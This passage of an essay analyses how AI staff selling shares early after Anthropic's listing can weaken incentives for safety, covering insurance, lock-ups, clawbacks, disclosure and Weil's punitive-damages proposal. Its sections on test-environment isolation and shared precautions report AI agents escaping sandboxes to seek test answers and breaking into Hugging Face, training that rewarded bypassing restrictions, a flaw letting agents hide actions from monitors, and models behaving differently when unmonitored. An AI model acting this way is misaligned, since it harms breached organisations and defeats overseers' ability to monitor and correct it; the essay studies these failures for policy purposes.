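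This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and a fully insured company gains nothing by being careful. Shavell found that compulsory insurance would then make things worse, since an uninsured company at least risks losing its own assets. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers much more easily than it could judge whether an AI company has tested a model well enough to rule out behaviour nobody has seen before.

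Companies also have little reason to buy this much cover voluntarily. When someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. For the AI company, the share would be 90%.

Even a company that wanted such a policy might not find one, because Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to provide it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the market for AI insurance is "nascent and evolving" and might leave the company with significant uninsured losses. The article compares AI with cyberattacks, which older policies covered without mentioning them until insurers excluded them and began to sell separate cyber insurance.

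Insurers have started writing AI exclusions as well. By April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to a report in The Information cited in the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 exclusions for generative AI filed across 49 states by the middle of the year. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but some of these cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large AI models.

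AI companies have little insurance cover. OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, summarising a Financial Times report. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. That settlement is 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its listing, so even a very large settlement by today's standards is far milder than the scandal in the table.

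When a company has no insurance, its shareholders bear the loss until the company runs out of money. In a scandal or a moderate lawsuit, the lack of insurance makes their loss larger, which gives a stronger reason to be careful to staff who still own shares but not to those who have sold. Once the company is bankrupt, victims bear the remaining loss unless a government steps in.

### Disasters that leave survivors

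The value of 0.4 for b in the worldwide disaster is the least certain number in the table. It depends on what the seller bought with the proceeds as well as on the disaster.

If a pandemic killed a third of humanity but left buildings and machines intact, there would be as much land as before but fewer people who wanted it. After the Black Death in the fourteenth century, rents in England fell and wages rose because land was plentiful and workers were scarce. A landlord who lived on rents would have a high b, while an owner who could feed his family from the land might care little about its price.

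Savings spread across many companies protect against the failure of any one of them, but they would lose value along with the whole economy if a third of all workers and customers died. They may give even less protection against a disaster that begins with AI, because investors would probably also sell shares in other AI companies and their suppliers. These shares already tend to move together. The chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix each fell by more than 7% the day after Anthropic's listing, amid growing worries about an AI bubble, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). An employee who had swapped Anthropic shares for shares in chip makers would still have faced most of the same risk.

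#### Shelters

An early sale can be worth more than the table shows, because the money can buy a shelter that is worth far more in a disaster than it cost. For $2 million, say, the researcher could buy a remote house with enough supplies to sit out a pandemic, raising his chance of surviving one from 50% to 90%. If he values his life at $100 million, the house is worth $40 million to him in a pandemic, so it is worth buying if he thinks the chance of a pandemic is above 5%.

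The house also leaves him with much less reason to prevent the pandemic. It cuts what a pandemic would cost him by 80%, from $50 million (half the value he puts on his life) to $10 million. Selling shares and saving the money has a far smaller effect.

So the most serious exception to the argument is a disaster that rich people can survive and others can't. It applies only to people who could pay for protection only by selling shares. A founder with enough money elsewhere could buy the house without selling any shares, and the engineer couldn't afford it even if she sold all of hers. Relying on the house would also be a gamble, because it would be useless against a virus that reached everyone or an AI system that hunted down survivors.

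#### Property after a loss of control

Savings could also lose their value because nobody enforces the owner's claim to them. A deed gives someone a house only if courts and police will remove anyone else who moves in, and a bank balance is useful only if the bank honours it. If AI systems took control from human governments, the courts, police and banks might disappear even if most people were still alive.

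Whether property kept its value would depend on how control was lost. If AI systems took over gradually, courts, banks and land registries might go on working, perhaps because the systems themselves relied on them, and savings might keep much of their value. A sudden takeover by systems with no use for human law could make every deed and account worthless, in which case b would be 1 even if people survived. A small group of humans who controlled the AI systems might also decide whose property to respect, and they would have little reason to favour people for having sold shares in 2027.

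Nobody has good evidence about which of these is most likely, but the formula shows how much the benefit of selling depends on the answer. Suppose the researcher thinks property rights have a 20% chance of surviving a loss of control, and that if they survive, his savings would keep 60% of their value. His savings would then keep an expected 12% of their value. If the shares would be worthless either way, selling them would save him an expected $1.2 million, compared with $6 million if he were sure that property rights would survive.

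But the shares might not be worthless, because courts that still protected bank accounts might also protect a claim on the profits of a powerful AI company. If the shares rose to five times their value while his savings kept theirs, selling would have cost him $40 million. Maresca's model of households racing to own a share of AI assumes that property rights survive in this way. A person who expects a peaceful transfer of control to AI therefore has some reason to keep the shares, while one who expects a violent transfer has little reason to either keep or sell them.

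### Whether holding rules last long enough

An early sale matters most when a single company collapses, so the obvious remedy is to make people wait before they sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends within a year, even for the founders. That is too short to do much, and the lock-up was never meant to hold anyone responsible for the company's later mistakes.

The companies whose systems AI models broke into during 2026 learned about it within months at most, but other faults could stay hidden for years. Anthropic warned in its filing, according to CBS News, that models used to build later models could pass on their flaws, which would be hard to detect or repair. A flaw that entered the company's models in 2027 might cause its first serious accident several product generations later, and lawsuits would take years after that. The delay has been much longer in the worst industrial cases. The asbestos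 maker Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982 because of claims over illnesses that usually appear decades after exposure.

Bear Stearns and Lehman made executives wait five years before selling the shares in each award, much longer than Anthropic does. But their top executives had been there so long that an old award became available to sell every year, and they sold it as they received a new one. An executive with one award from each of the past five years has to wait one to five years to sell them, or three years on average. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise once the share price reached certain targets, which usually took less than a year.

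Goldman Sachs used a stricter rule, making executives keep 75% of the shares they received until they retired. This rule encourages the most successful executives to quit, because they have a fortune in shares that they can sell only by leaving. Bebchuk and colleagues describe an alternative that would let executives sell no more than about 10% of their holdings each year. Bhagat and Bolton propose paying bank executives' bonuses only in shares and options that they can't cash in until two to four years after leaving office.

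| Rule | How long the holder stays exposed |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's lock-up for staff | About six months after the listing |
| Anthropic's lock-up for founders | Up to a year after the listing |
| Bear Stearns and Lehman share awards | Five years from each award |
| Selling at most 10% of holdings a year | Nearly half of the shares are left after seven years |
| Goldman Sachs | Until retirement, for 75% of awarded shares |
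| Bhagat and Bolton's proposal | Two to four years after leaving office |

The choice of rule matters a lot for the lawsuit that might halve Anthropic's value in 2029. On the company's actual schedule, the engineer can sell everything by the summer of 2027, before the lawsuit. A rule that made her wait five years from the award would also let her sell before then, because she received her options in 2022. If she could sell only 10% of her remaining holdings each year, she would still have about 73% of them after three years. The safety tests would then spare her an expected loss of about 3.6% of her stake while lowering the share price by 1% now, so she would have a selfish reason to propose them.

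Companies can also defer cash bonuses, paying them several years later if nothing has gone wrong. An employee waiting for a fixed sum loses it if the company fails but gains nothing extra if the share price rises. Unlike shares, deferred cash therefore discourages risks to the company without rewarding gambles. If an employee leaves after three years, the payment would have to be deferred for longer than that, because many of the risks would not have appeared by then.

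A clawback raises b in the formula by making people return money they have already received. If the researcher had to hand back half of his proceeds when the company collapsed, b would be 0.5, and selling early would save him $5 million instead of $10 million. Clawbacks that covered only bonuses would miss most of the money at stake. The Bear Stearns team made more than three times as much from selling shares as from bonuses, and the Lehman team more than five times as much.

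A clawback on share sales would be much harder to run. Employees would have to agree to it in advance, and many would want higher pay to make up for the risk of having to return their fortunes. Creditors would need the right to collect after a bankruptcy, because the company would no longer be there to do it. A longer clawback would cover more hidden faults, but there would be less money left to recover. If a fault from 2027 came to light in 2040, many former employees would have spent the proceeds or given them away.

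## Safety work that an early sale leaves exposed

On Anthropic's schedule, the engineer can sell all her shares by the summer of 2027. Doing so would weaken her selfish reason to support some kinds of safety work and leave others almost untouched. Early sales put a piece of safety work at risk when four conditions hold:

1. The company bears the cost of the work before she sells.
2. The harm that the work prevents would come to light after she sells.
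3. The harm would fall on the company while the rest of the world went on, so her money would keep its value.
4. People buying the shares can't see that the company has neglected the work.

The tests she could propose early in 2027 to guard against a lawsuit in 2029 meet all four if buyers know nothing about them.

Real cases are less clear-cut, because a failure might surface before she sells, or buyers might notice part of the neglect. Write C for the immediate cost of the work and B for the expected loss it prevents, both as percentages of the share price. Write s for the chance that the harm, if it happens, surfaces before she sells, and k for the fraction of the remaining benefit that buyers notice and pay for. The work is worth its cost to her when

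s·B + (1−s)·k·B > C

For her tests, C is 1% and B is 5%. If s and k are both zero, she pays 1% and gains nothing. If the lawsuit has a 30% chance of coming before she sells, the tests save her an expected 1.5%, which is more than they cost even if buyers notice nothing. If the lawsuit can't come before she sells, the tests are worth it to her only if buyers pay for more than a fifth of the benefit.

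The table shows how the conditions apply to seven kinds of safety work. It leaves aside that some of this work would also lower extinction risk.

| Safety work | Cost now | When neglect comes to light | Does selling avoid the harm? | Can buyers see the neglect? | Exposed to early sales? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation of test environments | Slower tests and training | Weeks to months | Yes | Not before a breach | Partly |
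| Security of models and internal systems | Staff, slower research | Days to years, or never | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Disclosure of incidents | Bad publicity | When an outsider finds out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Lost customers | Months to years | Yes, unless the misuse kills on a huge scale | Partly, by trying the product | Partly |
| Protection of vulnerable users | Less use of the product | A year or more | Yes | Partly | Yes |
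| Lawful training data | Licences or purchases | Three years or more | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Alignment research for much more capable systems | Computing power, researchers | Possibly years | Not in an extinction | Rarely | Hardly, if failure means extinction |

### How long failures have stayed hidden

The delay between a decision and its discovery has ranged from weeks to years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

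| Failure | Decision or event | Public disclosure or lawsuit | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm | June 27, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 24 days |
| Claude models entered outside systems during tests | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Up to four months |
| OpenAI released GPT-4o, which a family later blamed for their son's death | May 2024 | August 2025 | 15 months |
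| A hacker stole information from OpenAI | Early 2023 | July 2024 | More than a year |
| Anthropic downloaded pirated books | From 2021 | August 2024 | More than three years |

If each of these failures had begun on the day Anthropic listed, the engineer would still have owned at least 90% of her shares after 24 days and at least 55% after four months. She would therefore have shared in any loss from the two sets of break-ins. The other three failures would have become public after her last sale.

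### Isolation of test environments

AI companies run risky tests in sandboxes, isolated computers where a model can attempt a break-in without reaching a real system. OpenAI's sandboxes failed in the summer of 2026. During a hacking test, its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, went outside the sandboxes to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first messaged one another without authorisation on May 12 and first accessed the internet without authorisation on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the activity was.

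Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that on-call staff judged stopping the test unnecessary. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Its next tender offer came in August, so staff had no company-run chance to sell before the news broke.

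OpenAI also soon delayed some of its most important training runs, locked away the model mainly responsible, and put more computing power into monitoring. In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Such delays matter to shareholders because, as Anthropic told investors, new models drive usage and revenue.

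A company can't count on finding every breach so fast. The Hugging Face news prompted other companies to search their systems, and Anthropic then found that its own agents had escaped a test environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anadolu Agency reported that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems in tests going back to April. Anthropic had deliberately removed safeguards for the tests, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruder, these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

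In September, Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI agents had also broken into a government health data portal in June. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Security and disclosure

A spy copying a model would try to leave no trace, and would have more reason to hide than OpenAI's agents did when they hunted for test answers and overloaded an internal service until it failed. CBS News reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of theft by foreign governments and by insiders, including people who take jobs under false identities. If someone copied a model in 2027, the company might not find out until a suspiciously similar product appeared in 2029.

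Buyers of shares can rarely judge a company's internal security. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, published a pilot review of OpenAI that they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An ordinary investor would know far less than these reviewers.

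A company that discovers a failure can also choose to keep quiet. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, and The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024. Between those dates, employees sold shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital that valued the company at at least $80 billion. They sold knowing about a security failure that OpenAI had not disclosed publicly, though Thrive may have learned of it privately.

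Staying silent about a security incident is riskier for a listed company. Since 2023, SEC rules have required listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These rules now apply to Anthropic, but they concern threats to a company's own systems and data, so Anthropic may not have to report an incident in which one of its models breaks into another company's systems.

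Outside reviews can fill some of that gap, but companies may limit what reviewers examine. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). The warning signs in late May and the June 27 decision came before that period, although OpenAI described both in its own report.

### Misuse and harm to users

Safeguards against misuse reduce revenue because they block some customers' legitimate requests along with dangerous ones. Some failures become public soon. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that two months earlier it had caught hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Outsiders can also test these safeguards by buying access to a model and trying to get round them.

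Other misuse could take years to appear. A criminal group that used a model to design a weapon would still have to build it. If investigators never traced the design back to the model, the company would pay nothing, and even a permanent shareholder would have had no financial reason to prevent the attack. Early sales weaken the incentive to prevent misuse only when someone is likely to hold the company responsible.

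Lawsuits over harm to users show a similar delay. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests to release the model behind it, GPT-4o, in May 2024. OpenAI denied causing his death. Seven more lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users followed that November. OpenAI's staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in the 15 months between GPT-4o's release and the parents' lawsuit.

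Even rare harms could be expensive for OpenAI because so many people use ChatGPT. About 100 million people paid for it in the autumn of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed and courts awarded each victim's family $10 million, the total would be about $12 billion. A shareholder who expected to hold OpenAI stock for years would want to avoid that bill, but it would be only about 1% of the company's reported value.

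### Pirated training data

The longest delay concerns books. Federal judge William Alsup wrote in a June 2025 ruling that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. Authors sued in August 2024, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025. It paid $450 million on August 19, 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Another payment is due by September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, whichever comes first. People who bought Anthropic's shares at its listing are therefore helping to pay for decisions the company made years earlier.

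The timing fits the four conditions, since an employee could have benefited from the free books in 2021 and sold before the settlement. But a longer holding period might not have changed the decision. At an assumed $20 each, seven million books would have cost $140 million, more than the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first large funding round in May 2021. The settlement cost more than ten times as much as the books would have, but was still tiny compared with the company's value at listing.

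A founder who planned to keep every share could therefore have judged the shortcut worthwhile if it helped Anthropic grow faster. Larger penalties would probably do more to prevent this kind of harm than longer lock-ups.

### What the 2026 breaches cost shareholders

Some failures surface within weeks, but short-term holders bear the cost only if the share price falls when the news breaks, and there is little sign that OpenAI's did. In the August tender offer, weeks after the Hugging Face news, staff sold at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in the company's March funding round. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI bought the shares itself. By November, though, outside investors were reportedly paying much more.

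| Company | Value before the incidents became public | Value it reportedly sought in the autumn | Value in November | Rise | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 47% | 11% |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 55% | 25% |

OpenAI's November figure comes from press reports. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation from the company, which had announced the March figure itself. Reports also differ on the valuation OpenAI first sought. Two investors said it was $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), which would make the shortfall 17%. The company had raised $15 billion by November 12, half its original target, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25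 Trillion Valuation*.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's values rose by about half while news of the break-ins spread, so people who kept their shares did well. Both companies fell short of their goals, but this is poor evidence that investors penalized them for the breaches. Altman called the Hugging Face breach the most severe event OpenAI had seen, yet Anthropic fell further short than OpenAI did. Investors had also grown worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, which Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives as a reason for OpenAI's smaller target.

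OpenAI's business also changed between March and November. Its revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Its valuation might have been even higher without the breaches, but we can't separate their effect from everything else that happened.

An incident can cost a company money long after it makes the news. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what its agents had done instead of suing. The computing power would have cost about 0.01% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. But Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Axios reports that other states asked it to preserve documents. If those investigations end in large penalties,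 staff who sold in August will already have their money.

So far, employees who sold between a failure and its discovery would usually have made more by keeping their shares. OpenAI was worth at least $80 billion when staff sold during its silence about the stolen information, and $157 billion when they sold in November 2024, before the Raine lawsuit. By October 2025 it was worth $500 billion. That growth has far outweighed every penalty. Selling early would protect the engineer only if the failure were much worse, or if the company had stopped growing.

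#### Whether customers reward safety

Customers could reward a company's safety work before the engineer sells. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that the largest AI companies could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and partners. If he is right, a clean safety record could raise a company's revenue, and so its share price, within months.

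Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't show customers punishing unsafe companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins that quarter, but their revenue still grew by about 50% and 45%, respectively. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's growth disappointing and blamed it mainly on models that users liked less than OpenAI's. Customers who cared about safety may also have had no safer company to switch to, since Google and Meta disclosed incidents too.

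Investors reacted more visibly to a call for caution. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, lost more than $600 billion on September 14 and 15, after Amodei called for slower AI development. Traders feared that companies would buy fewer chips. Hindustan Times reports that prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that they would not cut investment, although enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped.

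Because of that reaction, visible safety work may not always protect the share price. If buyers see a company delay a product and conclude that it will earn less, they may pay less for its shares than if they hadn't known about the delay. In the formula, k would then be negative, and the engineer would have a reason to hide the safety tests as well as to skip them.

### Alignment research for much more capable systems

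Research on how to align much more capable systems costs money now, and years may pass before anyone knows whether it has worked. Share buyers can hardly judge this work, because even the company's own tests are unreliable. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety.

If a failure would cause extinction, an engineer can't escape it by selling shares, and holding them permanently adds almost no financial reason to pay for safety research that could prevent it. In one example, selling $10 million of shares removed only about 5% of a researcher's selfish reason to prevent extinction. A ten-year lock-up would therefore do little to get this research funded.

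Alignment work on today's models is different because its failures can hurt the company soon. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for bypassing their restrictions, which may have contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Correcting that behaviour can prevent a breach or a delayed launch within months, so even staff who will sell next year have a financial reason to want it. Some failures of more capable systems would leave survivors, and those who had sold their shares might be better off for it.

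Anthropic has said little about how much it spends on safety. In a draft prospectus, it described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said this work competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, but it gave no total. In a separate post in September, it reported that safety received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Those figures cover one sample week in July, exclude staff costs and don't show how much went to alignment research for future systems.

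Computing power may be a small part of what safety costs shareholders. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025 to train its models and run them for customers. Even if all of that had gone to research, 6% would be about $440 million, or 0.03% of the company's value at listing. The engineer's tests would delay a product and so lower the share price by 1%, a loss more than thirty times as large.

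Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company may have expected investors to dislike those sacrifices, and employees who planned to sell their shares soon after the listing would have had the same reason not to advertise them.

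## How neglect of company-level safety can raise the risk of extinction

A shared precaution is a safety measure that lowers both the risk of extinction and the risk of a company-level disaster, such as a lawsuit or scandal. For example, a barrier that keeps a model from breaking into a hospital's computers during a test might also keep a more capable model from escaping its developers' control. If early sales of equity led a company to drop shared precautions, they could raise the risk of extinction. The argument's third premise, that the timing of sales does not alter the chance of catastrophe, would then be false.

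### A programme that only some owners would pay for

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can spend $15 billion on better containment and monitoring of its models, which would cut the chance of a ruinous failure from 4% to 2%. Owners who keep all their shares would pay for this because it would save them $20 billion in expected losses. Owners who will have sold half their shares before the failure comes to light would save only $10 billion, so they would refuse.

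The programme would also cut the chance of extinction from 1.0% to 0.9%. If the early sellers decide, the chance would stay at 1.0%. They would still be no better off in an extinction than people who had kept their shares, but extinction would be more likely than with the programme.

Owners would also lose their money in an extinction, whether they held shares or cash. Lowering that risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth another $1 billion to either group. The totals become $21 billion and $11 billion, so early sales change the decision only when the cost lies between them.

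| Cost of the programme | Would owners who keep everything pay? | Would owners who sell half pay? | Extinction risk added by early sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 billion | Yes | Yes | None |
| $15 billion | Yes | No | 0.1 percentage points |
| $30 billion | No | No | None |

If the programme cost $15 billion, an owner would favour it only if she kept at least 70% of her shares until the failure surfaced, unless buyers noticed the programme and paid more for the shares she sold. If Anthropic's founders faced this choice and sold as much as their lock-up allowed, they would still own 71% of their locked-up shares in the summer of 2027 and would narrowly favour the programme. If the failure would not surface until 2028, they might have sold all of those shares by then. Other staff could be down to 55% early in 2027.

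These sums exclude the value owners place on their own lives. At $10 million a life, cutting extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each person. Someone who sells half their stake would take a net loss of 0.4% of it from the programme. For the engineer, whose 10,000 shares are worth $830,000 at the offer price, that is about $3,300, so she would still support the programme. If she sold everything, she would lose about $11,600, slightly more than the $10,000 benefit, and would refuse. An employee with Anthropic's average stake of $44 million who sold half would lose $176,000. Early sales are therefore most dangerous when people with very large stakes make them.

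At the same value of life, the reduction in risk would be worth $3.4 trillion to the American public, more than 200 times the programme's cost.

### How far the two risks share causes

In the example, halving the risk of ruin cuts the risk of extinction by 10%. Weil expresses this kind of overlap as an elasticity in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve a smaller harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, as in the example. Real elasticities are hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how often a precaution prevents extinction.

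Containment and monitoring probably have a fairly high elasticity. Before an AI system could kill everyone, it would have to keep its developers from stopping it, either by escaping its test environment or by concealing what it was doing. The OpenAI agents that left their sandboxes in 2026 were looking for test answers, but better barriers and faster responses to alarms would help against both kinds of system. The overlap between the two problems may shrink as models improve, because a company could catch every agent that doesn't try to hide and still miss one that has learned which actions the monitors record.

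Other measures prevent only public embarrassment. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers can avert a scandal, and licensing books can avert a lawsuit, but neither would hinder a system that had escaped control. If the company spent the $15 billion on measures like these, owners who kept their shares would still pay, and the chance of extinction would stay at 1.0% whoever decided. That chance could rise if the company took the money from its containment budget.

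Many failures can be met with either a quick fix or a lasting one. If a company's agents broke into a system, the company could block the network route they used, which might take a day, or change the training that had rewarded them for getting around restrictions, which might take months. Either would prevent the same break-in the following week. An owner who will sell her shares in six months needs the fix to last only that long, so she has reason to prefer the quick one. Plans to sell early can therefore affect which precautions a company takes, as well as how much it spends on them.

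A company also captures only part of the value of some shared precautions. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, points out that rivals can use the results of safety research without reducing their availability to the company that paid for it. If short horizons lead one company to cut such research, other companies lose the results too.

### Whether small failures warn people in time

A small failure can lower the risk of extinction if people notice it, trace it to a fault that could cause a larger one, and correct that fault in time. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators founded an institute to evaluate the safety of their plants. But people can get used to warnings. Engineers had found damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals after earlier flights, and NASA kept flying. In 1986 a seal of the same kind failed and the shuttle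 Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) writes that older firms in industries that have already seen catastrophes tend to manage rare, severe risks better. AI companies are young, and none has yet caused a catastrophe. Trout also warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could devastate the whole industry. If so, each company has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful.

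Planning to sell shares early can give owners a reason to delay warnings, which makes the warnings less useful. Suppose a company discovers that one of its agents has entered an outside system, and disclosing this would lower the share price by 5%. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 60% chance that someone finds out within three years, and the price would then fall by 20%. An owner who keeps her shares expects to lose 12% from silence, so she prefers disclosure. If she plans to sell in six months, and the chance of discovery by then is 10%, she expects to lose only 2% from silence, so she prefers to keep quiet.

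While a company keeps quiet about a fault, nobody outside it can learn from that fault. Anthropic found its own breaches after the news about Hugging Face prompted it to search. Six months of silence from OpenAI could have delayed that search.

### Weil's proposal for damages after near misses

Courts could give companies a stronger reason to heed small failures by making them pay for the larger harm they risked. Ordinary damages can't cover the worst harms, because no one can sue after an extinction and a company can't pay for harm far beyond its assets. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes punitive damages (payments beyond the harm a victim has suffered) when a smaller accident reveals that the company had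 risked a much larger one.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Its developers never wanted it to pursue its goal this way, and they could not have been confident beforehand that the harm would be this limited.

In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagined a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life and with eight billion people alive, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. The company would therefore owe $81 billion in punitive damages, even though neither disaster had happened.

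Weil divides that sum among the people who were actually harmed. One plaintiff's share is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

where N is the expected harm too large to collect, CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries. If the patients' injuries came to $100 million and one patient was due $500,000, her share would be 0.5%. With an average elasticity she would receive $405 million in punitive damages. If her injury had half the average elasticity, she would receive half as much.

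Under this formula, a company gains little from precautions that reduce only the small harms. If it halved the patients' injuries without lowering the catastrophic risk, it would save $50 million in compensation and still owe the $81 billion. If it halved the catastrophic risk instead, it would save $40.5 billion.

But a company that eliminated the small harms would owe no damages, however dangerous its system remained. Weil admits that companies might respond by removing these warning signs and leaving the danger in place. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* proposes giving the elasticity heavy weight, so that damages fall mainly on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That should help unless the company finds a cheaper way to prevent those accidents, such as training the model until it misbehaves only where it isn't monitored.

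#### Large risks and early sales

The proposal works less well for larger risks, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. At $80 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction, a company worth $1 trillion could pay in full for a risk of at most one in 80,000. The containment programme in the earlier example removes a risk of one in 1,000, for which the award would be $80 trillion. That award would bankrupt the company, and making the system ten times as dangerous would not increase what it pays.

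Even so, the threat of bankruptcy after a near miss could change the early sellers' decision. Suppose the company faces a 10% chance of a near miss that leads to such an award, and the programme would halve it. That would make the programme worth another $50 billion to owners who keep all their shares and $25 billion to owners who sell half, so both would pay for it. Owners who will have sold 90% before the near miss becomes public would refuse, because they would gain only $8 billion: $5 billion from avoiding the award, $2 billion from avoiding other kinds of ruin and $1 billion from avoiding extinction.

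Holding companies liable for near misses helps because near misses come before a catastrophe, while more of today's owners still hold shares. The share price should fall when investors learn of a near miss and expect a court to award damages, which could be years before the court decides the case. But the expected fall in price also gives an owner who is about to sell a much stronger reason to keep the near miss secret.

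#### What critics and Weil answer

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their systems. This matters more in AI than in most industries because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Weil uses the same fact to argue for liability, telling Filan that its main advantage is that the government doesn't have to know how to make a system safe, because the companies must work that out. Ramakrishnan and Weil can both be right, since the prospect of liability gives a company reason to reduce the dangers it knows about but also to avoid learning of others.

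Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before any harm occurs, that companies are investigating and reducing the risks. If the rules required proper containment, a company would have to provide it even if all its owners planned to sell their shares next month. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, had already given lawsuits a secondary role, mostly as a stopgap until regulation arrived. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the central problem. He doesn't oppose safety rules but doubts that regulators can write ones good enough to rely on alone.

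Filan worried that there might be no near misses to punish, because a system might be harmless or capable enough to do terrible things and get away with them. Weil answered that a capable system might still try to seize control and fail, or might care only about finishing its trial and not mind being caught. He also argued that no near miss has to occur, as long as companies think one is likely enough to prepare for. But he conceded that if some dangers give no warning, governments will need other tools for them.

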